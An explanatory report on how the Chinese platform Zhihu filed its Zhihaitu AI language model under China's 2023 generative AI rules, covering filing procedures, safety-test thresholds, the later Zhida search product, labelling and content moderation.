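# Zhihu's generative AI filing under China's 2023 Interim Measures

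## What China requires before a generative AI service opens to the public

Zhihu is a Chinese question-and-answer platform that also offers AI products. By November 2023, it had reportedly completed a filing for its own language model, Zhihaitu AI. China requires this filing before a generative AI service opens to the public.

The legal basis for the filing is the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the measures in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the ministries for education, industry and public security. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023, and the CAC runs the filing system.

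The Interim Measures apply, under Article 2, to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), written by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun a week after the rules took effect, warns that a trial version may count as public once enough people use it. The paper adds that a product sold to businesses may count if those businesses offer it to their own customers, and that a product may count even if it only calls another company's model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.

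The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text. 汉坤's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a line-by-line comparison from the same firm, shows the changes. The draft had no exemption for research. It required generated content to be true and accurate, while under the final text providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that a prohibited output could not recur. The final text keeps retraining as a remedy but removes the deadline. It also drops fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a duty to make users provide their real identities.

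The draft required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before serving the public. Article 17 of the final text applies these duties to a narrower class of services and drops the explicit requirement to complete them beforehand.

### The test in Article 17

Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing under the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The Interim Measures do not define the phrase, so lawyers borrow a definition from the 2018 security assessment rules. Those rules made certain online services inspect themselves but, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) noted, added no new limits on what people may post. They cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming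 and information sharing, and any service that includes such a function. A catch-all clause adds any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular action.

Zhihu matches this list almost word for word, since a site of public questions, answers and comments is both a forum and an information-sharing service. A writing tool kept separate from the discussion pages would probably still meet the test in practice, even though the test applies to the generative AI service and not to the company. 解 and 赵 say a service can qualify because it is open to unspecified users, or because it lets them comment, leave messages or publish. 王 and 杨, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, go further and advise companies to assume that any service providing information to the public may qualify. Under such a broad reading, nearly every public chatbot meets the test, which undoes much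 of what the final text had conceded.

### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

English sources use "registration", "filing" and "approval" almost interchangeably for procedures that differ a good deal.

Algorithm filing is the oldest requirement. The 2022 rules require providers that meet the test to enter their algorithms in a CAC online system, whether the algorithm generates content, personalises a feed, ranks items, searches and filters, or schedules and dispatches. The January 2023 rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for machine-made text, images, sound and video, extended this duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes three steps for filing. The company enters its own details, which CAC staff check by hand, then describes the algorithm, and finally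 names the products that use it. A company that buys its technology from a supplier must still file as the provider, even if the supplier has already filed.

Article 24 of the 2022 rules requires companies to file within ten working days after a service starts. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reads this as a sign that the drafters intended a simple notification. The CAC then has thirty working days to complete its review, though 解 and 赵 say it usually takes two to three months because companies so often have to correct their paperwork.

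Model filing (*beian*) has a less explicit basis in the legal text. Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and algorithm filing, but the CAC used that wording to create a second, more demanding review for generative AI. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and reports that they regard algorithm filing as largely a formality. Model filing, by contrast, involves repeated testing of the model itself.

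A provider that calls an already filed model without changing it can use registration (*dengji*), which is less demanding than a full model filing. According to *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (崔, 范 and colleagues, 2026), a company that fine-tunes the model or trains it further has a new service and needs the full filing. The guide lists misjudging this distinction among applicants' common errors.

The table below combines their account with *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the city of Guangzhou's guide to all three procedures.

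| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI services that meet the test; suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Providers of a self-developed or fine-tuned model that meets the test | Providers that call a filed model unchanged and meet the test |
| With whom | The CAC, online | The provincial internet office, then the CAC | The provincial internet office, which reports to the CAC |
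| Main documents | Letter of commitment; statement on responsibility for algorithm security; self-assessment report; text for publication | Filing form; security assessment report; service agreement; data annotation rules; blocked keywords; test questions; test accounts | Registration form; proof of which filed model the service calls; service agreement; blocked keywords; test questions; test accounts. No security assessment report |
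| Stage | Within ten working days after launch under the 2022 rules; often earlier in practice | Before launch | Before launch |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Model filing number | Launch number (上线编号) |

A company with its own chatbot typically completes algorithm filing before model filing, partly because of app stores' rules. Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi all require algorithm filing before they list a generative AI app, according to 王 and 杨. The two filing numbers belong to separate public lists, so an algorithm filing number does not show that a model has passed the heavier review. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the basic duty as a security assessment plus either model filing or registration.

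### A model filing, step by step

Provinces run the procedure somewhat differently. Zhihu has its headquarters in Beijing, and 崔 and colleagues set out the Beijing route as follows.

1. The company telephones the Beijing internet office and describes its model. The office emails an information form, which the company returns with an introduction to the model, and the company then waits its turn.
2. The office decides whether the service needs a model filing. If so, it calls the company in for a test on site, and hands over the actual filing form only after the model passes.
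3. Technical staff describe the model's architecture and uses, lawyers prepare the service agreement and privacy policy, and data staff write the security assessment report and an emergency plan.
4. The company submits the complete file with working test accounts.
5. The Beijing office reviews the file in form and substance. If it finds faults, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model and submits again.
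6. The CAC repeats the review with experts, consults the industry and public security authorities, and tests the model once more. A model that passes receives its number and a place on the CAC's published list. A model that fails at this stage has to go through the filing again.

Guangdong province asks for ten test accounts with the provider's safety filters switched on and ten without any filter. The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model itself produces, so a company cannot rely on a keyword filter to hide the model's unsafe output.

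崔 and colleagues allow about five months for preparation alone: one for cleaning data, two for training and two for adjustment. The review can then take several rounds. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, although some may keep doing so for a long time. Bit Wise also got conflicting answers on whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents, and on whether the company or the CAC starts the process. The Beijing steps describe practice around January 2026, so they are only a rough guide to what Zhihu faced in 2023.

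### What the security assessment measures

The assessment's substantive requirements come from Articles 4 and 7 of the Interim Measures. Under Article 4, which covers content, services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate violent or obscene material, false and harmful information, material that harms the national image, incitement to subversion or separatism, or promotion of terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. Providers must also take measures against discrimination, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, avoid harming other people's health, reputation, likeness or privacy, and improve transparency and accuracy.

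Article 7 requires providers to train their models on data and base models from lawful sources, without infringing anyone's intellectual property. They need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the training data's quality, including its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, and comply with China's other data laws.

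The criteria for when a model is good enough are in a technical standard, which has had three versions. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, on 11 October 2023. The finished document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), followed on 29 February 2024. It kept the draft's figures for keywords and test questions, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The version now in force is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. ModelBest, the start-up that developed Zhihaitu AI with Zhihu, is among its drafters. When Zhihaitu AI went through its filing,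 TC260 had published at most the October draft.

The current standard breaks Article 4 into 31 risks, grouped to match the article's five paragraphs. The groups cover core socialist values (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), the rights of other people (seven), and the accuracy and reliability of services in sensitive fields such as medicine (two). Providers build keyword lists and question banks around these risks and then draw samples.

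| Item | Minimum size or sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, with 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk; weekly updates | |
| Questions testing generated content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks; monthly updates | |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500; monthly updates | |
| Questions the model must answer | 500; monthly updates | |
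| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type (text, images and so on) | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Outputs, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
| Outputs, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
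| Refusal of forbidden questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of permitted questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A general-purpose model therefore has to give acceptable answers to political questions and cannot pass by refusing them all.

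Suppose a model gives safe answers to 940 of the 1,000 questions that people check and 925 of the 1,000 that software checks. It refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions (96%) and 12 of the 300 permitted ones (4%). It meets every numerical threshold for outputs. A second, more cautious model does better on safety, scoring 970 and 960, and refuses 297 forbidden questions. But it also refuses 24 permitted questions (8%), above the limit of 15. A model must meet every threshold to pass, so the second model fails the output test. Its developers would have to make it refuse fewer permitted questions without losing too much on safety.

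The provider writes the test questions, and a score of 90% is easier to reach if they are mild. TC260-003 let companies run the whole assessment in-house, provided that the legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts signed the report. The authorities' own tests are the main check on an overly favorable self-assessment.

It is also unclear how binding the figures are. GB/T marks a recommended standard, and most of the numbers are in an appendix labelled "for reference", although the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for outputs appear in the main text. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from a Washington research centre that translates such documents, doubts how closely companies rushing to release new models will follow the figures. The standard is harder to ignore for a company that wants a filing number, because 崔 and colleagues tell applicants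 to base their assessment report on it and note that some provinces want more than 10,000 keywords.

The latest version is stricter only in parts. TC260 previously required anyone building on a third party's base model to use a filed one. The model chapter of the 2025 standard has no such clause, but 崔 and colleagues still treat building on an unfiled foreign open-source model as a mistake.

### Penalties

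Article 21 refers violations first to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and sets no fine of its own. Where those laws have no applicable provision, the authorities may warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. Conduct that breaches public security rules or amounts to a crime falls under the police and criminal laws.

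For a consumer product, losing access to users is probably the greater threat. In 2025 the authorities acted against a Zhejiang face-swapping app that had launched without a security assessment, and the app was removed from app stores. In Jiangsu they found 50 websites and 42 apps without the required filing or registration and pressed them to file by a deadline. Shanghai's internet office opened its first penalty cases under the Interim Measures against three websites that had restored their generative AI functions after an order to take them down, 崔 and colleagues report.

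## How Zhihu's own model, Zhihaitu AI, was filed in 2023

Zhihu launched Zhihaitu AI on 13 April 2023, two days after the CAC published its draft Interim Measures. Zhou Yuan, Zhihu's founder and chief executive, and Li Dahai, its chief technology officer, presented the model at a company conference. According to 李文瑶's *知乎发布“知海图AI”中文大模型 已开启内测* (2023), the model already had one use, in a limited test, where it collected the answers to questions on Zhihu's trending list, combined them and showed readers an outline.

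About ten years earlier, Zhihu had let contributors write summaries of answers by hand, but it suspended the feature when the volume of content made the work too costly and difficult, according to Pandaily's *Online Q&A Platform Zhihu Releases Large-scale Model*. Zeng Guoyang, the chief technology officer of ModelBest, told the conference that the new model matched GPT-4 on the trending list. This is a developer's claim about one narrow task, and 李 gives no figures for it.

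### From the April launch to the November filing

Under the April draft, Zhihu would have had to file before opening the summaries to everyone. This may be one reason it kept the test small, though companies also limit tests for ordinary technical reasons.

A second test, of a feature called "search aggregation", began on 27 May. Feng reported in *China's Quora-like platform Zhihu embeds AI feature on Q&A service* that the feature compiled what Zhihu's contributors had written about a user's search topic into a single result. A CAC meeting had approved the text of the Interim Measures on 23 May, but the public did not see it until 13 July.

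*平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) points out that the final text's exemption for research and internal use greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model. Zhihu could therefore keep training and testing Zhihaitu AI without a filing as long as it did not offer the model to the public. No participant numbers have been published for either test, so it is hard to say whether either would have counted as a public service once the rules took effect.

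解 and 赵 report that on 31 July a leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, and a first group of models completed the filing at the end of that month. Neither Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* nor later press accounts name Zhihu among the companies in that group.

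Zhihu appears in the second group. On 6 November, TMTPost's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) reported that about 11 more models had completed the procedure, bringing the total to about 20, and named Zhihu among the companies. TMTPost's later article, *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024), lists all 11 and dates the group to 4 November. Besides Zhihaitu AI, the group included models from the delivery company Meituan, the financial group Ant, the security company Qihoo 360 and the start-up Moonshot AI.

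TMTPost uses "registration" in the first article and "approved" in the second for the same event. Both almost certainly mean model filing.

The period from 15 August to 4 November was only 81 days, while lawyers later allowed five months for preparation alone. Procedures may have been quicker in 2023, but Zhihu probably began preparing its filing before the rules took effect, perhaps while they were still a draft.

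### ModelBest's part

Zhihu worked with ModelBest, a Beijing company, through joint development and investment, and led a funding round in it in April 2023. At the launch, Zhou said Zhihu's strengths were its applications and data. This suggests that ModelBest did much of the model engineering, though no public account describes how the two companies divided the work.

Zhihu's posts were valuable training data. *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* (伊藤 and 高口, 2024) lists Zhihu among the discussion sites whose text went into the training corpus of WuDao 2.0, a model from a Beijing research institute. If Zhihaitu AI was also trained on Zhihu posts, the company would have had to show a lawful basis for using its contributors' writing and any personal information in it. Its statements to the regulator about training data are not public.

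ModelBest also had its own chatbot, Luca, which the press sometimes confused with Zhihaitu AI. Fan (2023), in *Zhihu raises curtain on large language model Luca*, credited Luca to Zhihu "in collaboration with" ModelBest. Feng, writing about the same weekend, described Luca as ModelBest's own product and Zhihaitu AI as the jointly trained model. The November list, as reported by TMTPost, supports Feng's version. It has "Mianbi Luca" under Mianbi Intelligence, ModelBest's Chinese name, and Zhihaitu AI separately under Zhihu.

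Press reports indicate that ModelBest filed separately, in the same group as Zhihu. The separate listings make it unlikely that Zhihu relied on a ModelBest model that had already passed, and neither company appears in accounts of the August group. The two models may still have been technically similar, since two services can share a base model and still need their own filings.

Zhihu had the duty to file because it provided the summaries and search on its own site. Its stake in ModelBest and ModelBest's share of the engineering did not affect this duty. ModelBest likewise has the duty to file for Luca, as its provider. ModelBest may also have had to make an algorithm filing for Zhihaitu AI as a supplier of the technology, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

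In practice, Zhihu would probably still have needed help from its partner, ModelBest. If ModelBest's engineers knew the model best, Zhihu could have signed the filing but could not easily have completed it or corrected the model alone.

### The entry in the CAC's register

The CAC first published its register on 2 April 2024, five months after Zhihu's filing. According to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services* (2024), the register gives each model's name, filing entity, territory and number. 伊藤 and 高口 counted 117 models in that first version, 51 of them from Beijing.

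Zhihaitu AI should be among them, but its entry remains unlocated. The details below therefore come from the company, the press and inference.

| Item | What is known about Zhihaitu AI |
|---|---|
| Model name | Zhihaitu AI (知海图AI) in company and press accounts; the exact wording in the register is unconfirmed |
| Filing entity | Unconfirmed; probably one of Zhihu's operating companies in China |
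| Territory | Probably Beijing, where Zhihu has its headquarters |
| Date | 4 November 2023 according to TMTPost; Zhihu gives only the month |
| Filing number | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear which company made the filing, because "Zhihu" is a group of companies. The listed parent, Zhihu Inc., is a Cayman Islands holding company with no operations of its own. Zhihu's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024), which contains its annual report for 2023, lists the two main candidates, both in Beijing. Zhizhe Sihai is a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary. Zhou Yuan formally owns almost all of the other, Zhizhe Tianxia, and Beijing's state broadcaster owns 1%, but Zhihu controls the company through contracts.

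Zhihu uses such contracts because Chinese law restricts foreign investment in some telecommunications and internet businesses. Judging by the group's structure, Zhizhe Tianxia is therefore more likely to have filed for a service on the public site.

Moonshot AI, whose model was in the same November group, publishes the filing details of its chatbot Kimi on its website, in *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026). No comparable notice from Zhihu is known.

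### "First batch" and "self-developed"

In his message to readers of Zhihu's *2024 Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, Zhou Yuan called Zhihaitu AI "self-developed" and placed it "among the first batch" of language models to receive regulatory registration. Neither claim fits easily with the accounts from 2023.

Read literally, the second claim conflicts with the press's numbering, which puts Zhihu in the second group. It also conflicts with the November 2023 date Zhihu has given investors, because the first group had finished in August.

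Zhou most likely meant "early". About 20 models had completed the filing by the time of the November reports. By the end of March 2025, the month Zhihu's board approved a summary of its report, the total had reached 346, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By then, the August and November groups could easily have looked like a single first wave.

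Zhou may instead have had a narrower category in mind, such as models from online communities. Companies and reporters do use the phrase this way. Huanqiu's *国内首个教育大模型“子曰”通过备案* (2023) calls the models of NetEase Youdao and TAL the first batch of filed education models, though both were in the November group with Zhihu. But Zhou named no category, so this reading has less support, and neither reading puts Zhihu in the August group.

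"Self-developed" is easier to reconcile with the earlier record. At the launch Zeng, speaking for ModelBest, called the model 合作自研 (roughly, "self-developed in cooperation"). The term distinguishes a model the partners built from one they bought or licensed. Zhou may have kept "self-developed" and left out the partner. In July 2024, TechNode's *China's Zhihu introduces AI tool to respond to users' questions* (2024) still described Zhihaitu AI as the product of a partnership with ModelBest, and as the model behind Zhihu's new search assistant.

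"Co-developed" is the more accurate description of the model that Zhihu filed. There is no evidence that Zhihu rebuilt the model on its own after the launch, which would explain the later description. In its report, Zhihu dates the model to 2023, calls it the company's first Chinese language model with a hundred billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and mentions no successor.

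### What Zhihu told investors

Zhihu's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so it has to describe its legal risks to investors. It has told them that Zhihaitu AI "received regulatory registration in November 2023". This is the company's clearest statement about the filing, and the month matches press reports.

The statement is part of a warning that Zhihu's investments in generative AI may not pay off. Zhihu adds that the rules are new, that further requirements could raise its costs, and that it cannot guarantee it will always meet them. It also mentions unresolved copyright questions about generated content. The warning does not give a filing number, name the company that filed, or describe the review.

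Zhihu separately tells investors that its operations comply "in material respects" with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, but does not promise that they will continue to. Those rules also apply to the ranking of ordinary posts, so the statement does not show that Zhihu completed an algorithm filing for Zhihaitu AI. In January 2024, TMTPost counted more than 240 models and AI projects on the separate list of deep synthesis algorithms. It is unconfirmed whether Zhihaitu AI was one of them.

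Lawyers write cautious statements like these for any listed company, so the statements are weak evidence of particular problems with the model. But Zhihu had lost access to users before, when Beijing's internet regulator ordered its app off Apple's and Android's stores for seven days in March 2018 over inappropriate content and poor community management.

### What remains unpublished

Zhihu has not published its security assessment, its test questions or its scores. It is also unknown how many rounds of review the model went through, or whether officials asked for changes to the model, its filters or its training data. The scope of the filing is unclear too. It may have covered the trending summaries, the search feature, both or a broader service.

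Zhihu says it reviews AI products for legal and ethical compliance during development, testing and launch, and that a dedicated team is responsible for this. But that account covers 2024 and includes no results for any model.

Other companies were more open about their controls in 2023, and their accounts give some idea of what Zhihu may have built. 伊藤 and 高口 describe slides that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, presented that June. Qihoo 360 checked both the user's question and the model's answer for sensitive words, and ended the conversation if it found any. Staff examined samples of the flagged conversations, and the company updated its word list every ten minutes. In August, Baidu described a similar system, with cleaned training data and controls on both inputs and outputs. It warned that overly strict controls would damage the model's creative ability. Zhihu faced the same legal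 requirements, but nothing public shows which of these methods it used.

Zhihu's filing is no evidence that Zhihaitu AI reached any of the pass marks in the later standards. TC260 published its first draft 24 days before the date TMTPost gives for the filing, so much of the testing had probably taken place before the draft came out. A lawyer's guide of 4 January 2024, 李瑛莉's *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规*, still cites the document as a draft. Officials may, however, have applied similar criteria informally in the autumn of 2023.

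## Zhihu's search assistant and the duties that follow launch

Zhihu launched Zhihu Zhida, an AI search product, in June 2024 and at first ran it on Zhihaitu AI. TechNode reported at the time that Zhida answered questions with a summary, a detailed answer and a list of sources linking to Zhihu pages. Zhihu says that tracing answers to their human writers reduces hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The links make errors easier to catch only for readers who open them, and a model can still misread the post it cites.

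Zhida soon drew on more than Zhihu posts. In October 2024, Zhihu added a search of more than 50 million Chinese and English documents and let users upload their own files. In February 2025, it added DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Zhihu's *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* describes a "Deep Thinking" mode that uses R1, a "Smart Thinking" mode that works out what the user wants before answering, and the original "Quick Answer" mode. Zhihu does not say which model runs Smart Thinking or Quick Answer, though it still lists Zhihaitu AI among its products. Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report* mentions "notable growth" in Zhida's use during the year but gives no user numbers in its business review.

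### Filing or registration

Within about eight months, a product built on Zhihu's own filed model had added another company's model. It is unconfirmed whether Zhida displays a filing or registration number, so the following is inferred from the general rules.

At launch, Zhida ran on a model that Zhihu had already filed. The 2023 filing plausibly covered search, since the company had been testing AI search summaries since May 2023. If it did, Zhihu may have needed no further model filing. If the filing covered only other uses, Zhihu would probably have registered Zhida instead, because *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* does not require the filed model to belong to another company.

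The addition of R1 is harder to classify. Li and Xu, in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, apply the usual distinction between filing and registration to companies that deploy DeepSeek's models. Under that distinction, Zhida needed only registration if a filing by DeepSeek covered R1 and Zhihu left the model unchanged. Because R1 can be downloaded, Zhihu could also have run a copy on its own servers. Guangzhou's guide allows registration for calls "through an API or other means", which probably include running an unchanged copy.

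Zhihu's description does not make clear whether the company changed R1. Zhihu says the upgrade drew on the community's "high-quality language materials", which could refer to retrieval or to training. In retrieval, the system gives the model relevant posts along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. Training on the same posts would change the parameters and require a full filing. Zhida lists its sources and lets users choose which ones to search, which fits retrieval better. But Zhihu also uses negative feedback as a reference for "subsequent model iterations", so it evidently adjusts at least one model.

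| Situation | Probable procedure |
|---|---|
| Zhida uses Zhihaitu AI as filed, and the 2023 filing covers search | No new model filing or registration |
| Zhida uses Zhihaitu AI as filed, but the 2023 filing does not cover search | Registration, or a change to the existing filing |
| Zhida uses R1 unchanged, and a filing covers R1 | Registration |
| Zhida uses R1 unchanged, but no filing covers R1 | Full model filing |
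| Zhihu fine-tunes R1 for Zhida | Full model filing |

Registration is a common route in Beijing, where Zhihu would have applied. By January 2026 the city had registered 147 AI applications, alongside more than 200 filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

Mercedes-Benz went through the full procedure even though its in-car assistant uses another company's model. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that the carmaker's Chinese sales company developed the Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant, which relies on Skylark, a model from the short-video company Douyin. The assistant handles voice commands, navigation and cabin controls in the electric CLA.

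The announcement gives no reason for the full filing. Most likely Mercedes-Benz fine-tuned Skylark, since an assistant that operates a car needs more adaptation than one that summarises documents. Officials may also have wanted a closer look at one of the first models that a foreign company had submitted. Audience size was probably not the reason, because the city expected the assistant to reach only about 70,000 vehicles a year. If Zhida needed only registration, it faced a lighter review than a car's voice assistant, even though it is a search tool on one of China's largest discussion sites. A rule based mainly on what the provider did to the model would produce that result.

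### When the model changes

Algorithm filing has the clearest deadline for updates. Li and Xu quote Article 24 of the 2022 rules, which gives providers ten working days to report a change in the information they filed, and twenty to cancel the filing after a service ends. The filed information includes the form of the service, the type of algorithm and the self-assessment report. Adding R1 would almost certainly have made an existing self-assessment outdated. Zhihu therefore probably had about two weeks to update its algorithm filing for Zhida, if it had one, or to file R1's use as a new algorithm.

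For model filing, Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers providers to the same 2022 rules on changes. It does not specify how much a filed model can change before it needs another review. A developer that improves its model every few weeks has to judge this for itself or ask the local internet office.

Under the deep synthesis rules, as 解, 任 and 周 summarise them, a provider must also carry out a security assessment when it launches a new product, application or function that meets the public opinion test. Zhida's document search, its R1 mode and the knowledge bases that users can share might each qualify. Registration spares an applicant from submitting a security assessment report, but it does not clearly remove this separate duty.

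### What a live service must show

A provider that has completed algorithm filing must show the filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published details. The CAC also expects a live service to give the name and number of the filed model it uses. Guangzhou's guide states only that companies "may" display the filing number or, for a registered service, the launch number.

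Like Zhihu's search assistant, Alibaba's search app Quark gives AI answers to searches. Quark's public notice lists the model's name, its filing number (Guangdong-quarkman-20231116) and its uses, which are conversation, information queries and writing. It also explains two of the algorithms behind the service and how to complain.

A similar notice for Zhida would resolve much of the uncertainty about it. If Zhihu registered the R1 mode, the notice should list DeepSeek's model name and filing number, and probably Zhida's own launch number. If Zhihu fine-tuned R1, it should have a filing number in its own name.

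### Illegal content and complaints

The Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them or restrict or suspend the service, keep records and report the activity. Under the deep synthesis rules, providers must also use software or human reviewers to check what users enter and what the system produces.

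Quark's notice describes how such checks work. Its health assistant first runs each question through a safety filter. Questions that fail get a prepared safe reply, and the rest go to the model. Another Quark assistant also checks the finished answer before showing it. Zhihu has not published a comparable description for Zhida, although it says it has an "intervention mechanism" for serious faults.

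Zhihu can block a question, filter an answer or remove a bad source without changing R1, which it borrowed. Retraining R1 would correct problems more thoroughly, but would probably require Zhihu to make a full filing. A registered service therefore has a reason to rely on filters and leave retraining to the model's developer.

Providers must also offer a convenient way to complain, publish the procedure and response times, and handle complaints promptly. Quark's operator lists an in-app channel, a telephone number and a postal address, and promises to answer requests about personal information within 15 days. Zhida has a feedback window for interface and functional problems. How many complaints Zhida receives and how quickly Zhihu resolves them are unknown.

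### User data and minors

Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user, or unlawfully pass inputs and usage records to others. In its 2025 report, Zhihu says it filters personal information out of training and retrieval with keywords and software that recognises names. It stores each user's interactions in a database reserved for that user, lets users withdraw consent and request deletion, and deletes data automatically when its retention period ends.

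Zhihu also says that no third party can access or retain raw user data, and that it signs non-disclosure agreements with outside model providers. The first claim is easy to accept if Zhihu runs R1 on its own servers. If it sends questions to an outside API, the company behind the API must at least process the text, and the agreement only limits what it may do with that text. Li and Xu note that DeepSeek's terms allow it to use inputs and outputs to improve its service. DeepSeek's developer terms make the developer responsible for handling end users' data lawfully. Zhihu may have negotiated different terms, but it has not said how it runs R1.

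The Interim Measures require providers to take effective steps to prevent minors from relying excessively on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. The 2022 algorithm rules separately require a mode for minors that limits content and time. Zhihu has a "Youth Mode" on its main site, but it is unclear whether Zhida is available in it. Stricter rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, requiring age checks and banning virtual intimate relationships for minors. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction and exclude ordinary question-and-answer tools, so they probably do not apply to Zhida.

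### Visible and embedded labels

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025 and require two kinds of label. A visible label uses text, sound or a graphic to show people that AI made the content. An embedded label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data saved with a file, and contains the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Software can read this label even if viewers never see it.

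Zhida's visible label would be a notice beside the answer. If Zhida let users export the answer as a file, the file's metadata would also have to identify Zhihu as the provider and give the content number. A user who copied a few paragraphs into a Zhihu post could leave out the notice, and the pasted text would carry no file metadata. Zhihu would then depend on the user to declare that AI wrote the text, or on its own detection software.

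This is one reason the labelling rules also apply to platforms that distribute AI content. They cover Zhihu both as a provider, because Zhida generates answers, and as a distributor, because it hosts text that users produce with AI tools of their choice.

### Provider and host

According to Zhong Lun (2024), a chatbot's operator has two roles under Chinese law, even if it doesn't run a discussion site. As a content producer, it must not create illegal material and must guard against vulgar or discriminatory material. As a platform, it must manage accounts, review what users publish, patrol the service and respond to emergencies and rumours.

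The Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar view in a copyright case that Li and Xu describe. The defendant ran an image service built on an open-source model, and users had trained the service to produce pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court called the operator both a content producer and a platform manager. It found no direct infringement, because the operator had not taken part in uploading or sharing the images, but held the operator liable for assisting infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. The ruling suggests that a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its users or a model that someone else built, though it concerns copyright and does not settle Zhihu's duties over political or other illegal content.

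Zhihu says that, as a provider, it conducts compliance reviews up to launch and regularly checks models and outputs afterward. By 2025 its developers were also reviewing past model performance for bias. That year Zhihu added a system it calls "Risk User Layering" to its product review. The name suggests that the system sorts users by risk, but the company does not explain the criteria or the consequences. It also gives no examples of products it delayed or changed after a review.

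Zhihu gives more figures on how it moderates users' AI text. In 2024, it introduced a tag for AI-assisted posts and muted more than 5,000 accounts for confirmed violations of its rules on AI content. The 2025 report says that users must tag any content made with AI, and that Zhihu tracks posting and commenting records to find accounts that rely too heavily on AI for low-quality material. It says Zhihu blocked an average of 16,000 non-compliant AI items and penalised 300 users a day.

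Over a year, those averages come to about 5.8 million items and 110,000 penalties. The penalty figure may not be comparable with the 5,000 for 2024, which counts muted accounts, because the 2025 figure may include warnings and repeat penalties for the same person. The 5.8 million items are more than twice the 2.66 million pieces of illegal and non-compliant content that Zhihu separately reports handling in 2025, so the company must count AI content in its own category.

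Zhihu reported all these figures itself. It does not say how often its detection software mistakes human writing for AI text, and such mistakes are a serious risk on a site where many people write long, formal answers. It also does not separate unlawful AI content from posts that are merely poor or untagged, so the totals are better evidence of how much Zhihu removes than of how well it meets its legal duties.

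## What the national register shows about Chinese AI governance

When Zhihaitu AI completed its filing in November 2023, it was one of about 20 models to have done so. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices on the register.

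### From press reports to official counts

The CAC published no list for about seven months after the first filings. Companies and reporters announced each group of models, and their counts sometimes differed. Reports of the first group's size range from 8 to 11 models.

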